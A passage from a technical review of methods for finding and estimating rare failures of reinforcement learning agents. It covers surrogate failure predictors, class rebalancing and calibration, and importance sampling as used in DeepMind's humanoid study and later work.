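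The random baseline suggests a failure probability of about 1% in Parking. In the other two tasks the simulator is random, so Biagiola and Tonella ran each configuration ten times and counted it as a failure only if the agent failed in more than half of the runs. A configuration in which the agent fails three runs out of ten adds to the failure probability but isn't counted as a failure.

Two bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology reused the Parking log and replaced the classifier. *Surrogate Reloaded* (Montero González, 2025) used a Bayesian neural network, which learns a distribution for each weight instead of a single value. *XGBoost as a Surrogate Model for Testing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Ramai, 2025) used XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Both theses compared the new model with a trained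 network from Biagiola and Tonella, and used each of the two models to guide a genetic algorithm.

| Predictor | Precision | Recall | F1 | Failures in 50 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indago's network, tested by Ramai | 10% | 42% | 0.16 | 15.0 |
| Indago's network, tested by Montero González | 11% | 48% | 0.18 | 15.0 |
| Bayesian network | about 14% | 31% | 0.19 | 19.1 |
| XGBoost | 44% | 53% | 0.48 | 17.7 |

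The Bayesian network's precision in the table is estimated from its other scores. Montero González reports 0.191 for both precision and F1, which is probably a copying error, because a precision of 0.191 and a recall of 31% would give an F1 of about 0.23.

XGBoost has a far higher F1 than the Bayesian network, but searches guided by it found slightly fewer failures. The search visits only the configurations ranked highest, and F1 at a 50% threshold shows little about those. Ramai also notes that XGBoost was tuned more thoroughly than Indago's network, so the comparison doesn't show that trees are better.

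### Weights in the loss

A classifier usually learns by minimizing cross-entropy, which penalizes a low predicted probability for the outcome that occurred. Let yᵢ be 1 if episode i is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and let sᵢ be the predicted failure probability. The weighted version is

L = −(1/N) Σ [w₁yᵢ log sᵢ + w₀(1 − yᵢ) log(1 − sᵢ)]

Here w₁ is the weight of an unsafe episode and w₀ is the weight of a safe one. Setting both to 1 gives ordinary cross-entropy. Indago gives each class a weight of N divided by twice the number of episodes in that class. For the later 70% of the Parking log, the weights are 14.9 for a failure and 0.52 for a success, so a failure counts 29 times as much as a success and the two classes have the same total weight.

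To see what this does to the predictions, take configurations whose true failure probability is q. Their average loss is −w₁q log s − w₀(1 − q) log(1 − s). Setting its derivative with respect to s to zero gives

s/(1 − s) = (w₁/w₀) × q/(1 − q)

The weights therefore multiply the predicted odds of failure by w₁/w₀. With a ratio of 29, a configuration that fails 5% of the time gets a score of 60%, and one with the average risk of 3.3% gets 50%, as if half of all episodes were unsafe.

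This does no harm in Indago, because the search only compares predictions with one another. Multiplying all the odds by 29 changes neither their order nor which input has the strongest effect on the prediction. But an operator who took the 60% literally would overestimate the risk twelvefold.

### Changing the data instead

Oversampling means copying failures. Including each failure 29 times has the same effect on the average loss as giving it a weight of 29. The copies add no new information, but they can make training steadier when the network learns from small batches. Without them, if 0.1% of episodes are failures, 88% of batches of 128 episodes contain no failures.

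Undersampling balances the data by discarding successes. In the later Parking log, it would keep 206 of about 5,950 successes and discard the other 97%. It makes more sense when each case takes a lot of work to collect. Biagiola and Tonella cite King and Zeng's *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001) for their weights. King and Zeng studied wars and other rare political events, and they recommend collecting all the events but only a sample of the non-events. Testers can't save work this way with random execution, because they have to run the safe episodes to find the unsafe ones.

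The effects of oversampling and class weights multiply if a designer uses both and calculates the weights from the original log. Suppose the designer copies the Parking failures until there is one for every two successes, then applies those weights. The model now trains as if about 94% of episodes were failures. Calculating the weights after copying avoids this.

Montero González and Ramai both used a search over settings to choose among these remedies. All ten of Montero González's best-ranked networks used class weights, and the one that found the most failures was also trained on copied and slightly altered failures. Ramai's search selected class weights and no oversampling. Neither thesis reports results with only the weights removed, so how much they help is unknown.

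SMOTE, the best-known method for creating synthetic examples, places a new failure somewhere on the line between two existing ones. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, a survey of the method and its variants, write the rule as

x_new = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ)

where xᵢ is a failure, xⱼ is one of its five nearest neighbours among the failures, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1.

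Montero González rejected SMOTE for Parking because a point between two failures may not be a failure. For example, Indago records a heading as a fraction of a full turn, so 0.02 and 0.98 point in almost the same direction, but their midpoint, 0.5, points the opposite way. Averaging two rows of parked cars can also produce half a car in a spot.

A tester with a simulator can run the synthetic configurations to get their true labels instead of guessing them. Ramai gives about 40 seconds as the typical run time for the parking agent, so running 200 valid configurations would take a little over two hours. Medical researchers, who supply much of the evidence on SMOTE, can't do this with synthetic patients.

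### Predicting the distance from failure

When a log has very few failures, Indago can predict how close the agent came to failing. Biagiola and Tonella tested this by making the tasks easier during training, for example by removing the parked cars. After they dropped the first 30% of episodes, the Parking log had 17 failures and the Driving log had 13. The Humanoid log still had 318, but those failures came from a temporary drop in performance and hardly ever recurred with the finished agent.

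They replaced the failure label with a number scaled from 0 to 1, where 0 means failure. In Driving, the number depends on how far the car strayed from the centre of the track. In Humanoid, it is the smallest gap between the robot's height and a height that counts as a fall. In Parking, it depends on how long the car took. The network learned to predict this number by minimizing the squared error, with extra weight on rare values because most episodes were far from failure.

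| Failures in 100 tests | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random configurations | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Re-running logged failures | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Indago with a classifier | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Indago predicting distance from failure | 3 | 12 | 10 |

This is the only remedy in Indago that gets more information out of safe episodes. The network learns almost as much from a car that nearly left the road as from one that did, whereas for a classifier the near miss has the same label as a car that stayed in the middle.

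The method depends on choosing a good measure. It brought no improvement in Parking, probably because a long episode can mean that the car started far from its spot. Duration would be an even worse measure with parked cars present, since a crash ends the episode early. The method also outputs a distance, so a tester who needs a failure probability still has to estimate how often each predicted distance ends in failure.

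### Correcting the probabilities

A designer who has rebalanced the data can undo the effect on the probabilities. Let πₜ be the failure share in the training data, after any weighting or resampling, and π the share in use. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a configuration is unsafe are its likelihood ratio times the odds of failure before anyone looks at it:

odds in training = likelihood ratio × πₜ/(1 − πₜ)

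odds in use = likelihood ratio × π/(1 − π)

Dividing the second equation by the first removes the likelihood ratio and gives the correction:

odds in use = predicted odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [πₜ/(1 − πₜ)]

Suppose a model trained on balanced data gives a score of 0.9, and the true failure share is 5.55%, as in SMARLA's driving data. The predicted odds of failure are 0.9/0.1, or 9. The odds in the balanced training data are 1, and the true odds are 0.0555/0.9445, or 0.0588. The corrected odds are therefore 9 × 0.0588 = 0.53, which is a probability of 0.53/1.53, or about 35%. If only one episode in 1,000 failed, the same score would mean a risk of 0.9%.

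In logistic regression, the logarithm of the odds is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs, so the correction only changes the constant. King and Zeng recommend this correction when researchers have kept all the events but few non-events. They also warn that ordinary logistic regression tends to err in the other direction in small samples, underestimating the probability of rare events.

The corrected probability can't be more precise than the estimate of π. Five failures in 1,000 episodes give an interval of 0.16% to 1.16% for π, so a score of 0.9 from a model trained on balanced data could correspond to a corrected probability anywhere from 1.4% to 9.6%.

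The correction also assumes that failures in the training data resemble those that occur in use. Copying failures at random, discarding successes at random and weighting all preserve this resemblance, but SMOTE and adding failures from an older policy don't. The model's predicted probabilities must also fully reflect the altered share of failures, which isn't guaranteed.

In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested the correction on random forests and gradient-boosted trees, using five public datasets with between 1.4% and 35% positives. Liu measured calibration by sorting predictions into ten bins and comparing the average prediction in each bin with the fraction of positives. The average gap between the two, weighted by bin size, is the expected calibration error, which is 0 for perfect calibration.

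| Training method | Average calibration error |
|---|---|
| No rebalancing | 0.052 |
| Class weights | 0.058 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 |
| Copying positives | 0.064 |
| Discarding negatives | 0.186 |

Discarding negatives was by far the worst method. On the dataset with 1.4% positives, it raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this to the training set having only about 50 cases, because another random sample of that size gave an error of 0.397. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of the changed share of positives. The changed share alone could explain the error, since a model that learned only that half the cases are positive would have an error of 0.486.

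Class weights and copies did far less damage than the odds formula predicts. One likely reason is that each tree in Liu's random forests grew until each leaf contained only one class. The share of positives in such a leaf is 0% or 100%, whatever weight the positives have.

The same thing could explain why the correction failed on SMOTE. With gradient boosting, the correction raised the average calibration error from 0.090 to 0.096. Liu suggests that interpolation had altered what positives look like, but the models' predictions may also never have fully shifted to match the 50% share of positives in the training data. On a dataset of incomes, balancing by discarding negatives raised the error from 0.022 to 0.123, while SMOTE raised it only to 0.024. If a model's predictions have barely shifted, applying the full correction makes them too low.

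A safer method is to learn the correction from cases the model hasn't seen, with failures at their natural rate. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from scores to probabilities, and isotonic regression fits a rising step function. They reduced SMOTE's calibration error to 0.021 and 0.025. But both methods need failures to learn from, and Liu set aside 30% of the training data for this. In a log with 20 failures, the same split would leave six for calibration and 14 for training.

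A low calibration error can be misleading when failures are rare. On a dataset with 1.4% positives, an error of 0.008 is more than half the average risk. A model that predicted 1.4% for every case would have zero calibration error but would give no warning of which cases are more likely to fail.

### Rebalancing or moving the threshold

The odds formula implies that weighting is often an indirect way to change the threshold. If failures count c times as much as successes, flagging cases that score above 50% is the same as flagging cases whose true failure probability is above 1/(1 + c). When c is 29, that threshold is 3.3%. A designer could instead train without weights and use that threshold, which would keep the probabilities usable and let the designer change the threshold later without retraining.

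The two are exactly equivalent only if the model can represent the true probabilities. A simpler model will make errors somewhere, and weights shift those errors away from the failures. So rebalancing should help weak models more than strong ones, and the evidence that Intharah and colleagues collected mostly fits this.

The best evidence for oversampling comes from Kovács (2019), who tested 85 oversampling methods on 104 datasets. SMOTE raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88 for decision trees and from 0.86 to 0.90 for support vector machines. But Kovács didn't test strong ensembles, class weights or tuned thresholds. Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022) included strong models and found that balancing helped only the weak ones.

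Intharah and colleagues also ran their own benchmark, comparing SMOTE with no resampling on pairs of a dataset and a learning method. SMOTE gave a higher geometric mean of the two classes' recall, which depends on the threshold, in 83.5% of pairs. On metrics that don't depend on the threshold, it scored higher in only 49.7% of pairs for AUROC and 34.3% for AUPRC. With random forests and gradient boosting, tuning the threshold without resampling gave a geometric mean about 0.04 higher than SMOTE did.

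The evidence on calibration is more one-sided. According to Intharah and colleagues, van den Goorbergh and colleagues (2022) found that undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE all made logistic regression strongly overestimate the risk of the rare outcome. None of the three raised AUROC, and moving the decision threshold balanced false positives and false negatives just as well. Carriero and colleagues (2025) simulated other machine-learning methods and found that models trained without rebalancing were always at least as well calibrated as rebalanced ones, which recalibration could not always fix. Andersen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion on ten clinical datasets with more than 600,000 patients. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), which re-evaluated published clinical models, also advises against routine rebalancing when a doctor needs the actual risk.

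Most of this evidence comes from medical and other tabular data. Indago's inputs are also short rows of numbers, so the results should apply to it fairly well, but less well to monitors that use camera images. If a failure predictor outputs probabilities, a sensible default is to train it without rebalancing and choose the threshold afterwards. Class weights are worth trying if the network doesn't learn from the few failures in its training data, or if only the ranking matters, as in Indago.

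### Rebalancing in the wrong order

The most common mistake is to rebalance the whole dataset before splitting it. For example, if 20 of 1,000 episodes are unsafe, repeating each unsafe episode until it appears 49 times gives 980 safe and 980 unsafe episodes. A test set made from a random 30% of these has about 294 of each, and nearly every failure in it has an exact copy in the training set.

A useless predictor could memorize the training failures and otherwise flag 2% of episodes at random. On this test set, it would flag all 294 unsafe episodes and about six safe ones, so its precision would be 98% and its recall 100%. On 300 new episodes, six of them unsafe, it would flag about six, but almost all of those would be safe. Its precision and recall would both be 2%.

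SMOTE causes the same problem less visibly, because a synthetic failure in the training set may be very close to the test failure it was partly generated from. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of papers applying SMOTE resample the whole dataset before splitting it. They also cite Vandewiele and colleagues (2021), who found more than 20 studies of premature birth whose near-perfect scores fell sharply when the data were split before resampling.

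Ramai likewise describes oversampling the Parking log before the split. This can't have inflated the final scores, because the chosen model used no oversampling, but it could have distorted the comparison of settings.

Balancing the test set inflates precision, even if the designer split the data before resampling. Ramai's XGBoost model has a precision of 44%, and its scores imply that about 5% of the test set were failures and that the false-positive rate was about 3.4%. On a balanced test set, the same model would have a precision of 94%. If the finished parking agent fails once in 100 random configurations, as Indago's baseline suggests, a model with the same error rates would have a precision of about 13%.

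The designer should therefore split the original episodes first, rebalance only the training part, and leave the validation, calibration and test sets unchanged. In cross-validation, this means repeating the rebalancing inside every fold.

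## An agent that fails once in 110,000 episodes: DeepMind's humanoid study

STARLA and Indago search for failures, but neither can estimate how often the policy fails. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind had already tried to find failures and estimate their rate in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018, presented at ICLR in 2019), by combining a failure predictor with importance sampling.

They tested two kinds of agent. One drives a simulated car around a randomly generated track and fails if the car hits a wall. The other controls a simulated humanoid that starts in a random standing pose, and it fails if the humanoid falls over.

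The humanoid agent trained on fewer than 300,000 episodes and ended up failing about once in 110,000. Uesato and colleagues point out that even 300,000 random test episodes would have more than a 5% chance of containing no failures. At exactly 1 in 110,000, the chance is (1 − 1/110,000)^300,000, or 6.5%. A team could therefore test the agent for as many episodes as it trained on and still see no failures. By the rule of three, that result would show only that p is below about 1 in 100,000.

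### Changing the distribution and weighting it back

In this study, the starting condition x covers only what the tester can set before the episode, such as the track or the pose. Other randomness stays outside the tester's control, so the same start can end safely in one episode and badly in the next. Let f(x) be the probability that the agent fails from x, and P(x) the probability of drawing x from the stated distribution. The failure probability is then

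p = Σ P(x) f(x)

where the sum runs over all starts (for continuous starts it becomes an integral).

Importance sampling draws the starts X₁, …, Xₙ from a proposal distribution Q instead of P. If Cᵢ is 1 when episode i fails and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ Cᵢ P(Xᵢ)/Q(Xᵢ)

Each episode's weight is the ratio P/Q. If a pose is ten times as likely under Q as under P, a failure from that pose counts as a tenth of a failure.

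To see that the estimate is unbiased, take the expected value of a single term. The proposal draws x with probability Q(x), the agent then fails with probability f(x), and the failure counts P(x)/Q(x). The expected value is

Σ Q(x) f(x) P(x)/Q(x) = Σ P(x) f(x) = p

Q cancels, so the estimate is right on average even if the proposal is poor. This is the main difference from STARLA, whose genetic algorithm has no known Q to divide by.

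The cancellation fails wherever Q(x) is zero, because the proposal never draws those starts. Q must therefore be positive at every possible start from which the agent can fail. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) gives the same condition. If a proposal leaves out starts that account for 40% of the failure probability, its estimates will average 60% of p, no matter how many episodes are run.

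### Why the best proposal uses a square root

The choice of Q affects the variance of the estimate, which is the mean square of one term minus p², divided by n. Since C is 0 or 1, C² equals C, and the mean square is

Σ Q(x) f(x) [P(x)/Q(x)]² = Σ P(x)² f(x)/Q(x)

The best proposal makes this sum as small as possible. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives a lower limit. For any two lists of numbers a and b, it states that (Σab)² ≤ (Σa²)(Σb²), with equality only if the lists are proportional. Let a be P√f/√Q and b be √Q. Then Σab is ΣP√f, Σb² is 1 because probabilities add up to 1, and Σa² is the mean square. This gives

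Σ P(x)² f(x)/Q(x) ≥ [Σ P(x) √f(x)]²

The two sides are equal when P√f/√Q is proportional to √Q, which means

Q(x) ∝ P(x) √f(x)

The best proposal therefore multiplies the ordinary probability of each start by the square root of its failure probability. Chen and Choe (2017) had proved a more general version a year earlier in *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models*. Their result also covers outcomes with degrees of severity, which Uesato and colleagues left open.

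If every start has at least a small chance of failure, drawing starts in proportion to P(x)f(x), without the square root, gives the same variance as plain Monte Carlo, so learning f brings no benefit. The proposal is P(x)f(x)/p, and putting it into the mean square gives Σ P(x)p. This sum equals p, which is also the mean square for plain Monte Carlo.

For example, suppose 1% of starts are hard, with a 9% chance of failure, and the other 99% are easy, with a 0.01% chance. The overall failure probability is then almost exactly 0.1%.

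| | Plain Monte Carlo | Proportional to P × f | Proportional to P × √f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hard starts drawn | 1% | 90% | 23% |
| Weight of a failure from a hard start | 1 | 0.011 | 0.043 |
| Weight of a failure from an easy start | 1 | 10 | 1.3 |
| Episodes for a relative error of 10% | 100,000 | 100,000 | 16,600 |

Easy starts account for about a tenth of the failure probability. The proposal in the middle column rarely draws them, so failures from easy starts are very rare. Each one has about 900 times the weight of a failure from a hard start, so a single one makes the estimate jump. With the square root, easy starts still make up 77% of the episodes, and their failures have a moderate weight.

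If the tester controls all the randomness, each start either always fails or never does. Then f is 0 or 1 and equals its own square root, so the square root drops out. The best proposal draws only failures, in proportion to their ordinary probability. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) calls this the failure distribution. Every episode drawn from it fails and has weight p, so one episode would give the exact answer. But calculating that weight requires already knowing p.

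If some randomness remains, even the best proposal leaves some variance. In the extreme case, every start is equally risky, meaning f(x) is constant, and importance sampling doesn't help.

### Drawing starts by rejection

The tester doesn't know f and has to use a predictor's estimate of it. Let g(x) be the square root of the predicted failure probability. Uesato and colleagues draw from the proposal by rejection sampling:

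1. Draw a start x from the ordinary distribution P.
2. Calculate g(x), which is between 0 and 1.
3. Accept x with probability g(x). Otherwise discard it and return to step 1.
4. Run the agent from the accepted start and record whether it fails.
5. Repeat until n episodes are complete.

The procedure draws x with probability P(x) and keeps it with probability g(x). Accepted starts therefore have the distribution P(x)g(x)/M, where M is the average of g under P. Dividing P(x) by this gives a weight of M/g(x), and the estimate is

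p̂ = (M/n) Σ Cᵢ/g(Xᵢ)

The tester can estimate M by averaging g over a large separate batch of starts, without running the agent.

With a perfect predictor in the example above, M would be 0.0129, so the tester would draw about 78 starts for every one accepted, and would simulate only the accepted ones. Xu and colleagues' predictor, which is more elaborate than DeepMind's, took about a millisecond to rate a start. At that speed, rating 78 starts takes less than a tenth of a second, while Xu and colleagues note that a single simulator run can take tens of seconds.

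Each accepted start gets one episode, whereas *Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models* (2018) allows several runs from the same input. With a given proposal and a fixed number of episodes, repeating starts can't lower the variance, because it leaves fewer independent starts. Repeating them makes sense mainly when setting up a new start takes a lot of time or compute.

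Multiplying every predicted probability by the same constant doesn't change the estimate. If all predictions are 100 times too high, g and M are both ten times too high, and the weight M/g stays the same. A predictor for importance sampling therefore needs the right ratios between starts, but it doesn't need to be calibrated.

### Learning from weaker agents

The humanoid agent fails too rarely for it to be practical to train the predictor by running the final agent and recording which starts lead to failure. Three hundred thousand episodes would contain about 2.7 failures on average. Collecting 100 failures would take 11 million episodes, enough for plain Monte Carlo to estimate p with a relative error of 10% without the predictor.

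*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes this as a general requirement of importance sampling, which needs many failures to learn where to sample. Chen and Choe propose using part of the budget for a pilot sample. In the simpler version of their method, the pilot should grow in proportion to n^(2/3), which is about 600 when n is 15,000. A pilot of 600 random episodes of the humanoid agent would have a 99.5% chance of containing no failures.

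Uesato and colleagues instead trained the predictor on the agent's training log, because earlier versions of the agent failed much more often. STARLA and Indago later used training logs too. The predictor takes as input the start and information about the agent, such as how far training had progressed and how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions. When the predictor rates new starts, the inputs about the agent are set to match the final agent.

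An idealised case shows when this works. Suppose the failure probability factorises into

f(x, θ) = h(θ) s(x)

where θ describes the agent, h(θ) is how failure-prone it is overall, and s(x) is how difficult the start is. For example, an agent halfway through training might fall in 2% of episodes from an easy pose and 20% from a hard one. If training makes it 10,000 times less likely to fall from any pose, the final probabilities are 0.0002% and 0.002%. A predictor trained only on the weaker agent would overestimate the risk by a factor of 10,000, but the ratio between the poses is still 1 to 10. The proposal and the weights are therefore exactly right.

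Real agents don't improve so evenly. Training may remove nearly all falls from one type of pose but few from another, which changes the ratios too. Uesato and colleagues examined how much of the early log to leave out. Leaving out more makes the remaining data more relevant to the final agent but also removes most of the failures.

DeepMind's estimate of p still comes entirely from new episodes of the final agent. The log only influences where those episodes start.

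### What the method saved

Uesato and colleagues measured search and estimation separately. Their search draws many random starts, runs the agent from the riskiest one, and repeats this until the agent fails. The search needs no importance weights because one confirmed failure is enough.

For estimation, they asked how many episodes are needed to estimate the true failure probability p to within a factor of 3 with 95% confidence. An estimate p̂ is within a factor of ρ if it lies between p/ρ and ρp. For a true rate of 1 in 110,000 and ρ = 3, this allows anything from 1 in 330,000 to 1 in 37,000. That range is wide, but it's enough to tell an agent that fails once in 100,000 episodes from one that fails once in 1,000.

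| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Median episodes to a first failure, random starts | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Median episodes to a first failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction | 200-fold | 3,300-fold |
| Episodes for an estimate within a factor of 3, plain Monte Carlo | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes for an estimate within a factor of 3, importance sampling | 750 | 15,000 |
| Reduction | 15-fold | 34-fold |

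The reported figure of 510,000 episodes for plain Monte Carlo is about right. At a failure rate of 1 in 110,000, that many episodes contain 4.6 failures on average, so the estimate is within a factor of 3 if the tester sees between 2 and 13. The chance of seeing 0 or 1 is e^(−4.6) × (1 + 4.6), or 5.6%, and the chance of seeing more than 13 is negligible. A 95% chance of being within a factor of 3 requires an average of about 4.75 failures, or 520,000 episodes. For any rare failure with probability p, the same accuracy takes about 4.75/p random episodes.

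The guided search found a humanoid failure thousands of times faster, but most of its episodes still ended safely. It needed a median of 33 episodes to find a failure, which means the agent failed from the selected starts about 2% of the time. If an operator used the same predictor to refuse dangerous starting poses, about 98% of its alarms would be false, even for the poses it ranked most dangerous. In driving, the median was 5 episodes, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 13%.

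Estimation gained much less than search because it has to account for every type of failure, not just the easiest to find. If all humanoid failures came from starts with a 2% chance of failure, the ideal proposal would reduce the number of episodes about 2,000-fold, but the actual reduction was 34-fold. So either many failures came from starts that looked less dangerous, or the predictor's ratios were very inaccurate.

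A 34-fold reduction is still valuable because it shortens a test from more episodes than the agent's whole training to 15,000. Uesato and colleagues say that, overall, their approach takes minutes to hours instead of days. They don't count the computation used to train the predictor, which is reasonable if simulation takes most of the time.

The researchers also used the method to choose among 50 agents. Random testing couldn't rank 36 of them, because agents with no observed failures all have an estimated failure rate of zero, however different their true rates are. In 10,000 random episodes, an agent that fails once in 100,000 would have no failures 90% of the time, and one that fails once in a million would have none 99% of the time. Importance sampling can distinguish such agents because it makes both fail often enough to compare them.

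### When the predictor misses a failure

The biggest weakness of the method is that a final agent can fail in ways its earlier versions didn't. For example, early humanoids might fall because they can't balance, while the final one might fall only when it tries a fast recovery step it learned late in training, which the log would contain nothing about.

Data from Xu and colleagues suggest that this is a real concern. When they re-ran starts with the final agent, about 30% of its failures in Parking, 57% in Humanoid and 44% in DonkeyCar came from starts logged as passes. These figures overstate the problem, because some outcomes differed from the log only through randomness in the simulator, and a predictor can rate a start as risky even if its one logged episode went well.

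They also tested predictors on starts unlike those in the log. For parking spots missing from the training data, a standard neural network had an AUROC of 0.43, worse than the 0.5 of random guessing. Importance sampling guided by such a predictor would tend to undersample failures and could easily need more episodes than plain Monte Carlo.

If the predictor outputs exactly zero for a dangerous start, it breaks the condition on the proposal and biases the estimate. A very small output keeps the estimate unbiased in theory, but in practice the result is nearly the same.

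Suppose the failures that the predictor predicts add 2 in a million to p. It also misses a group of starts that make up 0.1% of the ordinary distribution. The agent fails from 1% of those, which adds 10 in a million, so the true p is 12 in a million. If the proposal draws a start from the missed group only once in 100,000 episodes, each failure from that group has a weight of 0.001/0.00001, or 100.

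In a test of 15,000 episodes, the expected number of failures from the missed group is 0.0015. So in 99.85% of tests, no such failure occurs and the estimate is about 2 in a million, a sixth of the true value. In the remaining tests, one failure adds 100/15,000 to the estimate, which makes it more than 500 times the true value. The estimate is correct on average, but a tester runs the test only once and will almost certainly get the low number.

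You can't tell from the standard error that a test has missed the heavily weighted failures, because the standard error is computed from the same sample. The weights in that sample will be small and similar, so the interval will be narrow. The Wald interval has a milder form of the same fault.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest running plain Monte Carlo in parallel. This is an excellent safeguard for finding failures. If the tester alternates between guided and random starts, the first failure takes at most about twice as many episodes as the better method would need alone, even if the predictor is useless.

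The safeguard is much weaker for estimating p. In the example above, 15,000 extra random episodes would have only a 16% chance of containing a failure. A failure would be good evidence against the estimate of 2 in a million, under which the chance of seeing one is only 3%. But five times out of six, the random test would find no failures and appear to support the estimate. A 95% chance of seeing a failure would require 250,000 random episodes, which would use up most of the episodes saved.

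Another option is to mix the two distributions, for example by drawing a tenth of the starts from P and the rest from the guided proposal. If the weights use the mixture's probabilities, no weight can exceed 10, so a single failure can't make the estimate far too high. But in the same example, 15,000 episodes would contain only about 0.015 failures from the missed group on average, so the estimate would nearly always be too low.

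Choosing the safest of many agents makes the problem worse. If the predictor misses one agent's main failure, that agent gets a low estimate and may be chosen for that reason. A tester who picks the agent with the lowest of 50 estimates should test the chosen agent again on new episodes, including as many random ones as the budget allows.

### Later tests of the approach

*Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers* (Vardhan and Sztipanovits, 2022) tests DeepMind's search on a simulated car that has to brake before hitting an obstacle 100 metres away. One version varies only the car's initial speed, and the other also adds a patch of road with varying size, position and friction. The paper compares DeepMind's predictor with a Gaussian mixture model, which fits a few bell-shaped clusters to the logged failures and draws new starting conditions from them. The table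 gives the average number of episodes needed to find a failure, based on 100 failures per method.

| | Only speed varies | Speed and road patch vary |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes used to train the agent | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Random starts | 10,738 | 22,252 |
| DeepMind's predictor | 6 | 36 |
| Gaussian mixture model | 3,991 | 4 |
| Both models, alternating | 3 | 5 |

In both versions, random testing needed more episodes on average than the agent's training, as with the humanoid when the target was an estimate within a factor of 3. The predictor reduced the number of episodes needed about 1,800-fold and 600-fold, respectively. The speed-only version is an easy test, though. If the car crashes only above a certain speed, a crash rate of 1 in 10,738 puts that speed at about 79 miles per hour, and the predictor only has to learn that higher speeds are more dangerous.

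Vardhan and Sztipanovits also found that the predictor's performance varied a lot, depending on how the agent's training had gone. They attribute this to policies that don't improve steadily. An agent can get worse late in training and then recover, which fills the end of the log with failures that no longer apply to it. Limiting the size of each policy update helped only a little. Uesato and colleagues had also observed that robustness doesn't always increase during training. The averages in the table don't show how much the predictor's performance varies, since they appear to describe one trained agent per version.

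The Gaussian mixture was the better method in one version and by far the worse in the other, so alternating between it and DeepMind's predictor was sensible. DeepMind also updated the mixture model after finding a failure with the predictor. This lets a search adapt to the final agent.

Biagiola and Tonella found smaller gains when they used DeepMind's search as the baseline for Indago. The search found about 13 times as many failures as random starts in Parking and about five times as many in Driving. In Humanoid, both averages round to 1 failure in 100 tests, although they report that the search still did significantly better. The gains couldn't have been near 3,300-fold, because if 1% of random tests fail, no search can do more than 100 times better.

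Xu and colleagues tested the same kind of search with newer predictors. Their own predictor is a world model, a network that learns from the log how episodes unfold step by step. From a given start, it simulates several complete episodes, including the agent's actions, and averages their predicted outcomes. Each search rated 3,000 random starts and ran the agent from the 50 rated riskiest. The table gives the average number of failures that weren't already in the log.

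| New failures in 50 tests | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starts | 0.5 | at most 4 | fewer than 1 |
| Search with a standard classifier | 2.0 | 11.6 | 4.2 |
| Search with one world model | 4.6 | 12.7 | 7.7 |

Averaging ten world models raised the numbers to 6.6, 21.5 and 12.2. Xu and colleagues also found that the predictor ranked starts less accurately in all three tasks when the imagined episodes were shorter. In Parking and DonkeyCar, using the same trained network to judge the start directly, without imagining an episode, was also clearly worse. This suggests that some of the predictor's errors come from guessing the outcome from the start alone.

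However, a predictor that works for search may not work for importance sampling, which needs the ratios between risk scores to be correct and not just their order. In DonkeyCar, the world model sometimes predicts that the car keeps driving past the point where it really crashed, which pushes the risk scores towards zero. Xu and colleagues note that the order can still be correct, and they use only the order. But if the scores shrink unevenly, a proposal based on them would draw some dangerous starts far too rarely.

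These three later studies confirm that logged data from weaker agents can help find failures, with gains of up to about 5,600-fold. None of them estimated a failure probability, so they did not test DeepMind's 15-fold and 34-fold savings in estimation.

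## A walking robot that fails in 0.036% of runs: importance sampling in 2026

DeepMind's testers controlled only the start of each episode, so each episode's weight was a single ratio. A walking robot keeps stepping onto new ground, and a tester who wants to see more falls has to change many random draws in a row. The episode's weight becomes a product of many ratios, which can make importance sampling far less accurate.

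In *Self-Evolving Learning for Embodied AI with Criticality Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. At each step, the simulator puts a bump or a hollow near the robot. The obstacle's distance, sideways offset, radius and height each take one of ten values, which gives 10,000 possible obstacles, all equally likely under the stated distribution. The robot has 40 steps to reach its destination. An episode is unsafe if the robot falls or gets stuck, or if its body or thigh hits something with a force above 80 newtons.

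The baseline policy fails in an estimated 0.0358% of episodes, or about one in 2,800 random rollouts. Estimating that rate with a relative error of 10% requires 100 failures, which take about 280,000 rollouts to collect. The rate applies only to the simulated ground, where bumps of every size are equally common, unlike on real ground.

### The criticality model and its proposal

He and colleagues call their failure predictor a criticality model. It is a small neural network with 56 inputs: 36 numbers for the robot's state, 16 for the height of the surrounding ground and 4 for a candidate obstacle. The last four steps of each failed episode count as positive training examples. All other steps count as negative, and the training set keeps about one in 100 of them.

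Discarding 99% of the negatives multiplies the predicted odds of failure by about 100. Two obstacles with true risks of 0.1% and 10% would get scores of about 9% and 92%, so a hundredfold difference in risk becomes a tenfold difference in score. This compression affects the sampling's efficiency but doesn't bias the estimate of p.

At each step, the network scores all 10,000 obstacles, which takes about 0.2 milliseconds. The sampler then draws obstacle s with probability

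q(s) = 0.99 × C(s)/ΣC + 0.01/10,000

where C(s) is the score of the obstacle and ΣC is the sum of all the scores. The second term is a safety mixture. One time in 100, the sampler ignores the scores and draws from the ordinary distribution, so every obstacle keeps some chance of appearing.

The weight of a step is the ordinary probability of the obstacle, 1/10,000, divided by q(s). An obstacle that the sampler draws 1% of the time has a weight of 0.01. The weight W of an episode is the product of its step weights, and the estimate is

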